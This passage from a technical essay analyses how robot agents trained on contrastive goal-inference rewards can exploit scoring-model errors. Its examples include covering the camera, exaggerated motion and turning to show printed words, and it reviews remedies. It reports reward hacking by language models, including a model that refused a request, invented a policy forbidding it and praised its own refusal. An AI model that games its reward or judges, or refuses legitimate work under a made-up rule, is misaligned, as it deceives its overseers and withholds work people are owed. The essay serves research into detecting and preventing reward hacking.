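But the arm can also choose what the camera sees. Suppose it happens to turn its wrist camera towards the printed word, and the scoring model gives that view too high a score. Training then teaches the arm to do this whenever its instruction is the shelf. The view of the word now does reveal the instruction, and an observer who knew how the arm behaves would be right to rely on it. A more accurate goal-inference model might therefore reward the behaviour just as much, even though it began as an exploited error. A designer could cover the text in the recorded images and score them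 again. If the score drops, the reward came from the text rather than the position of the cup.

### Can comparing instructions make errors bigger?

The contrastive formula suggests that an agent can exploit the scoring model's mistakes. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the gripper covers the camera, so the images fit all three instructions equally badly. The scoring model then makes the same small error in two situations, rating the shelf 0.01 too high.

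| Behaviour | Shelf (true) | Sink | Box | Posterior of "shelf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cup on the shelf | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| The same, with the error | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Covers the camera | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| The same, with the error | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.85 |

The error barely changes the reward for completing the task, but it gives covering the camera the highest reward in the table. If the raw score were the reward, the same error would be harmless, because 0.011 is far below 0.18.

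This assumes that errors have roughly the same absolute size everywhere. If they shrink with the score, the effect mostly disappears. For example, raising the shelf score by 10% moves the posterior for the covered camera only from 0.33 to 0.35. How errors scale depends on the scoring model, but they are likely to be large relative to the score for images unlike its training data.

A contrastive reward also gives the agent more errors to exploit. An agent trained on the raw score benefits only from errors that overrate the true instruction, while one trained on a contrastive reward also benefits when the model underrates an alternative. If the two logarithmic scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in their difference is about 1.4 times as large.

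However, the comparison still cancels errors that affect every instruction equally. Some errors in Schroeder and colleagues' table, such as credit for a gripper that is merely near an object, may be of this kind, and a contrastive reward would be an improvement in those cases.

The formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger in practice. The closest measurement is Luo and colleagues' rescoring of stored drawer episodes, where the subtraction favoured the wrong drawer. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 also described a successful pull when the drawer was shut, even though the researchers had only asked it to describe the video, so the mistake didn't depend on being told the task. A model that mistakes the shut drawer for an open one will rate "pull the drawer out" above "leave the drawer shut", and comparing the two instructions would confirm the mistake.

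## What keeps the reward tied to finishing the task?

A more accurate scoring model would still reward exaggeration and open signalling, so something else has to tie the reward to finishing the task. Nobody appears to have tested the remedies below on an agent trained on a contrastive reward with a language model as judge, so the last column gives the nearest evidence.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Evidence |
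|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute term | Unlimited exaggeration, odd gestures | Slight overshoot, scorer errors | Derivation, one indirect robot comparison |
| Failures as alternatives | Stopping early, acting out the task | Anything unlisted or that the scorer can't see | Robot reward models trained on failures |
| Completion check as a gate | Reward for unfinished tasks | Exaggeration on the way, errors in the check | One close experiment, several related ones |
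| KL penalty, early stopping | Nothing completely, but they limit how far the agent drifts | Every route, given enough training | Language-model judges |
| Several scorers | Errors they don't share | Shared errors, exaggeration, open signalling | Language-model judges |

### Adding an absolute term

The contrastive posterior ignores how well a trajectory fits its own instruction in absolute terms, so one repair is to reward that fit as well. Take the agent on the line, with its target at 1, one alternative at 0 and an observer who expects errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent now maximises

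log P − k (x − 1)² / (2 × 0.25)

where P is the posterior of goal 1 and k sets the strength of the penalty. The raw score's logarithm is −2(x − 1)², so this is the same as adding k times that logarithm to the reward. Moving right raises log P at a rate of 4(1 − P) and raises the penalty at a rate of 4k(x − 1). The two are equal at the best position:

x − 1 = (1 − P) / k

The overshoot equals the observer's remaining doubt divided by k. Some doubt remains at any finite position, so the agent always overshoots a little.

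| k | Best position | Posterior there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, further is always better | approaches 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.886 |

The same term also corrects the ranking in the cup example. Putting the cup on the shelf scores highest when k is between about 0.06 and 8.5. Below that range the odd gesture wins, and above it the raw score dominates and dithering near the table wins again. The range is wide, but it comes from invented numbers. The method also assumes that raw scores are comparable between trajectories, which InfoNCE training doesn't guarantee. The term also brings back any errors in the raw score, such as Robometer's high scores for the wrong drawer.

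Robot planners have long penalised path length for a similar reason. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) describes earlier work on legible motion that used such a penalty, and the trust region applies the same idea as a hard limit. Neither the penalty nor the limit requires the robot to reach its goal, so the absolute term in a contrastive goal-inference reward has to measure how well the agent's behaviour fits the task.

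Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, compared absolute and relative rewards. They trained three versions of a vision-language model. One rated progress from 0 to 1, one judged whether the task was complete, and one picked which of two frames was closer to the goal. In simulation, all three improved robots that had already learned from demonstrations, and the progress rating helped most. But the relative version compared two moments under one instruction, so the result is only indirect evidence about rewards that compare instructions. Wu and colleagues also retrained more of the network for the progress version, which may explain part of its advantage.

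### Failures as alternatives

The alternatives can include "did nothing", "tried and failed" and "acted out the task without doing it". Nobody would give an agent these as instructions, so adding them changes the question from "Which instruction was the agent given?" to "What did the agent do?" A robot arm that wavers without starting the task fits "did nothing", and one that stops with the cup in the air fits "tried and failed".

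The scoring model has to distinguish these outcomes from success, as with the instruction to hold the cup above the shelf. Suppose a designer adds "acted out the task" as an alternative alongside the shelf, sink and box instructions. A scoring model that can distinguish acting out the task from completing it might give this alternative 0.2 for the odd gesture and 0.02 for the completed task (invented numbers). A model that can't would give the alternative the same score as the shelf instruction.

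| Behaviour | Posterior of "shelf", scorer recognises acting | Posterior of "shelf", scorer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the cup on the shelf | 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75 | 0.18 / 0.40 = 0.45 |
| Makes an odd gesture | 0.009 / 0.209 = 0.04 | 0.009 / 0.018 = 0.49 |

With the second scoring model, both rewards fall by about half and the gesture still wins.

Robometer made this kind of mistake when Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested it on pouring. A person gave one failed attempt a credit of 0.4, but Robometer's progress score rose to 0.77 based only on the cup's motion. After Robometer was adapted on failures that an operator staged by guiding the robot's arm, its final score was close to the person's rating.

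Videos of people making mistakes are easier to collect because they need no robot, and a simulator can label its failures automatically. Adapting Robometer on the simulated failures barely changed its score for the failed pour, yet after reinforcement learning the robot poured successfully in 12 of 20 trials (60%), compared with 7 of 20 (35%) with the original Robometer. With so few trials, the gain is uncertain, and better recognition of acted-out pours may not have caused it.

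### When the observer knows

An observer could also take into account that the agent gains from being recognised. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) analyses a similar problem, in which a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who just wants to get somewhere uses the grass half the time, and a person who is teaching the robot always does. Suppose the grass is equally likely beforehand to be allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. The robot should then assign a probability of two thirds to the grass being forbidden if the person was just walking, and be certain of it if the person was teaching.

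Assuming that someone is teaching when they aren't leads to overconfidence. Milli and Dragan prove that, under their assumptions, this mistake is at least as bad as taking a teacher's behaviour at face value. They also tested robots on demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that took their behaviour at face value did slightly better than the one that assumed they were teaching, although the difference wasn't significant.

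On the line, an observer who expects agents to exaggerate reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. With k = 0.1, agents stop at 1.34 if their goal is 1 and at −0.34 if it is 0. An observer who expects this assigns target 1 a posterior of 0.966 instead of 0.881 when the agent stands exactly on it. The agent then gains less by overshooting, so its best position moves back to about 1.18. If the observer and the agent keep adjusting to each other, the position settles at about 1.22.

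An observer who knows about the reward may make the signalling problem worse. An agent told to use the shelf gains reward by gesturing at it, so the observer should treat the gesture as even stronger evidence of that instruction. The observer should also doubt that the cup has moved, but a posterior over instructions can't express that doubt.

### Completion first, recognition second

A stricter remedy rewards recognition only when a separate check finds the task complete:

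R = C(τ) · P(g | τ)

C is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The odd gesture, the announcement and the half-finished task now earn nothing.

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained an agent with a reward close to the one in question, and the agent could earn the goal-inference bonus only after completing the task. A simulated robot arm arranged three blocks into any of 35 goal configurations. After a success, the agent used its own policy to calculate how probable its actions would have been under each goal, then applied Bayes' rule. If the most probable goal was the one it had been pursuing, it earned 1 on top of the task reward of up to 3. The calculation involved no language.

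The agent with the bonus could infer its goal from its own trajectories 95.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for an agent without the bonus. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also gave both agents 500 situations, each with two goals that a single final arrangement could satisfy. The agent without the bonus produced the same arrangement for both goals 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the agent with the bonus. This test compares where the blocks ended up, so a private code in the arm's movements can't explain the difference. The researchers didn't train an agent with an ungated bonus, so how much the gate contributed is unknown.

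Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right in the Right Way* that the factor multiplying task completion in the gate must be positive, or finishing the task can lower the reward. The logarithm of the posterior is never positive. With log P in place of P, a failed episode earns 0, while a completed one with a posterior of 0.82 earns about −0.2.

Even when the recognition factor is positive, multiplying completion by it can favour an agent that finishes less often. Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its tasks with an average posterior of 0.6, and another finishes 60% with a posterior of 0.98. The second gets a higher average reward, 0.59 against 0.54. If recognition is instead a small bonus on top of a fixed reward for completion, C · (1 + 0.1 P), where C is completion and P is the posterior, the first policy gets 0.95 and the second 0.66. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' reward has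 this form.

Evidence from language models also supports gating. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, reports that models stopped gaming rewards for desirable behaviours once those rewards depended on a correct answer. It also warns that gating fails if the agent almost never meets the condition for reward, because the agent then has nothing to learn from. In that case, the guide recommends training on examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

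A partial gate that requires a valid output file can also help, though the file may still contain the wrong answer. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), agents earned no reward if the file was missing or malformed, such as plain text saved with a Word extension. One small model's training reward kept rising with this rule but collapsed after step 40 without it.

Recognition could also serve as a tie-breaker. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning steps only when the correctness check provides no learning signal. In the training method it builds on, this happens when every attempt at a problem gets the same verdict, including when they all fail. A goal-inference reward should break ties only among successful attempts, because among failures it could favour odd gestures that reveal the goal without achieving it.

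### What does recognition add after that?

If the check is accurate and only completion matters, the goal-inference term adds nothing useful and may make the agent take detours. One reason to keep the term is that other agents or people may have to learn from what the agent does. In the block experiment, a second agent watched 100 demonstrations of each goal. It identified the goal 49.6% of the time when its teacher had trained with the term, and 30.9% when the teacher had trained without it. It also reached more of the goals itself, 62.7% compared with 50.2%.

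A second term can also compensate for a poor check. Damani and colleagues multiplied correctness by a network's estimated probability that a person had written the answer. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, this combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, whereas a model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. In a separate bug-fixing test, the human-likeness score alone didn't improve accuracy. But their network compared answers with human examples, and a recognition score has no such examples, so it could reward a clear signal that also passed the flawed check.

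The term might also guide an agent early in training, before it succeeds often enough to learn from the check. Video-editing agents in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) earned extra reward for good intermediate steps. With a fixed weight, that reward kept rising after update 30 while outcomes got worse. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the damage, but the final average across three types of task was only 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone.

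All this requires a completion check, which a designer may have wanted to avoid building. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software, describes systems that query the live environment after the agent acts instead of judging its recorded trajectory. This works well for checks such as whether a file exists. Another system trains agents to collect screenshots as proof of success. This makes judging easier but lets the agent choose what the judge sees, which is how the robots with wrist cameras fooled GPT-5.

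### KL penalties and early stopping

In theory, a KL penalty gives strong protection when the reward is a posterior, because no behaviour can earn more than 1, but it works best for an agent that is already competent. Under the exponential tilt, with β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of odd gestures to completed tasks by about five. If the starting policy completes the task in 30% of episodes and makes the gesture once in a million, the gesture stays negligible. If it instead starts with random movements and makes the gesture 100 times as often as it completes the task, the ratio grows to about 500.

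Experiments with language-model judges are less encouraging. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and evaluated them with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every trained model's gpt-oss-120b score eventually fell while its training reward approached the maximum. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak score. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline.

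Early stopping is useful if someone can tell when to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a small model according to how confidently it answered "Yes" when asked whether its own solution was correct. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 30% to over 90%. Much later in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Stopping earlier would have preserved the accurate model, but choosing when to stop required knowing the correct answers.

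Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They trained models using a judge's scores for criteria the models couldn't see. At intervals, they showed the model the criteria, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the criteria. With a weak judge, this gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of when answer quality peaked, as judged by three stronger models. The method doesn't transfer directly to goal inference, because the agent already has the instruction.

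### More than one scorer

An ensemble averages the scores of several models, so an error in one earns the agent less. For this to work, the models have to make different errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles reduced gaming but didn't end it, partly because their members shared errors. Rentschler and Roberts tried an ensemble of four models from different families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed as before because the trained model found phrases that most judges accepted. An ensemble offers even less protection against exaggeration and open signalling, since accurate observers would all identify the instruction correctly.

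Revealing the true answer to the judge on 1% of problems largely prevented the collapse. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Raising the judge's confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the reward by about 0.1, while a wrong answer that the judge gives a probability of 0.0001 lowers it by about 9. When the true answer is revealed on one problem in 100, the loss roughly cancels the gain from the others. For a robot, the equivalent would be to check completion properly in a small random share of episodes and penalise failures heavily, though nobody seems to have tried this with a goal-inference reward.

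A held-out scorer, which evaluates the trained model but takes no part in training, can miss the same tricks. When Liu and colleagues trained models with judges that reasoned before scoring, the models also scored very well with the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b. One model had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. Gpt-oss-120b still scored this highly after several rewrites of its prompt. The training judges had learned to score from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so the two had much in common. But GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the same model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

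Retraining the scorer on known tricks may not work either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining barely changed the reward model's test accuracy and didn't stop the gaming. Adding penalties for newly discovered tricks during training kept training useful for longer, but each penalty came only after its trick had appeared.

Changing the comparison during training could reduce the reward for exaggeration. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of a judge's criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always counted towards the reward. The judge applied the same criteria to all attempts at the same question. On science questions, scores from a stronger judge fell by 21.5 points from their peak without this change, and by 18.0 and 16.4 points with it.

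A contrastive reward could resample its alternative instructions in the same way. On the line, if the alternative to goal 1 is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the average log posterior is highest at 1. This requires alternatives on both sides of the target.

### Measuring the gap

A designer can look for the problem by plotting recognition and completion separately during training. At regular intervals, the agent attempts a fixed set of instructions from fixed starting positions. The designer records the average posterior and the share of tasks completed, checking completion from the simulator's state or by having people watch the outcome. Yang and colleagues did something similar every 20 steps with a second judge that cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. On medical questions, the second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's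 score rose to 72%. A constant bias in either judge would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions.

Two rising curves don't prove that the reward is safe. In the drawer experiments, success and wrong-object failures increased together. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate is more sensitive because it counts only what the judge has newly begun to reward. Adapted to goal inference, it would be

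exploitation rate = newly recognised but unfinished episodes / newly recognised episodes

An episode is newly recognised if its posterior is above a threshold and was below it at the previous checkpoint. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the original version of the rate based on these episodes rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge. It stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge, so a better judge reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

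Changing the alternatives after training can reveal exaggeration. Suppose one agent on the line stops at its target, 1, and another has learned to stop at 2. Against the original alternative at 0, their posteriors are 0.88 and 0.998. When the designer adds an alternative at 3 and rescores the same trajectories, the first agent's posterior stays at 0.88 and the second's drops to 0.50. The test works only if the new alternative lies in the direction of the overshoot, so it helps to try several. If the agent receives the list of alternatives as input, the designer can also rerun it with a different list. The task is the same, so a different route suggests that the agent is optimising for distinctiveness. Scoring the trajectories with a model that was not trained alongside the agent would help expose a private code.

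People should also watch the trajectories with a high posterior but a low raw score, such as the odd gesture. Raw scores may not be comparable across scenes, so a sensible cut-off is the lowest few per cent among verified successes for the same instruction and a similar starting position. They should also watch a random sample of the other high-posterior trajectories, because one with a convincing announcement or a misread drawer can have a high raw score too. For finished tasks, a comparison with an agent trained only on completion would show how much the extra recognisability adds to path length, time and side effects.
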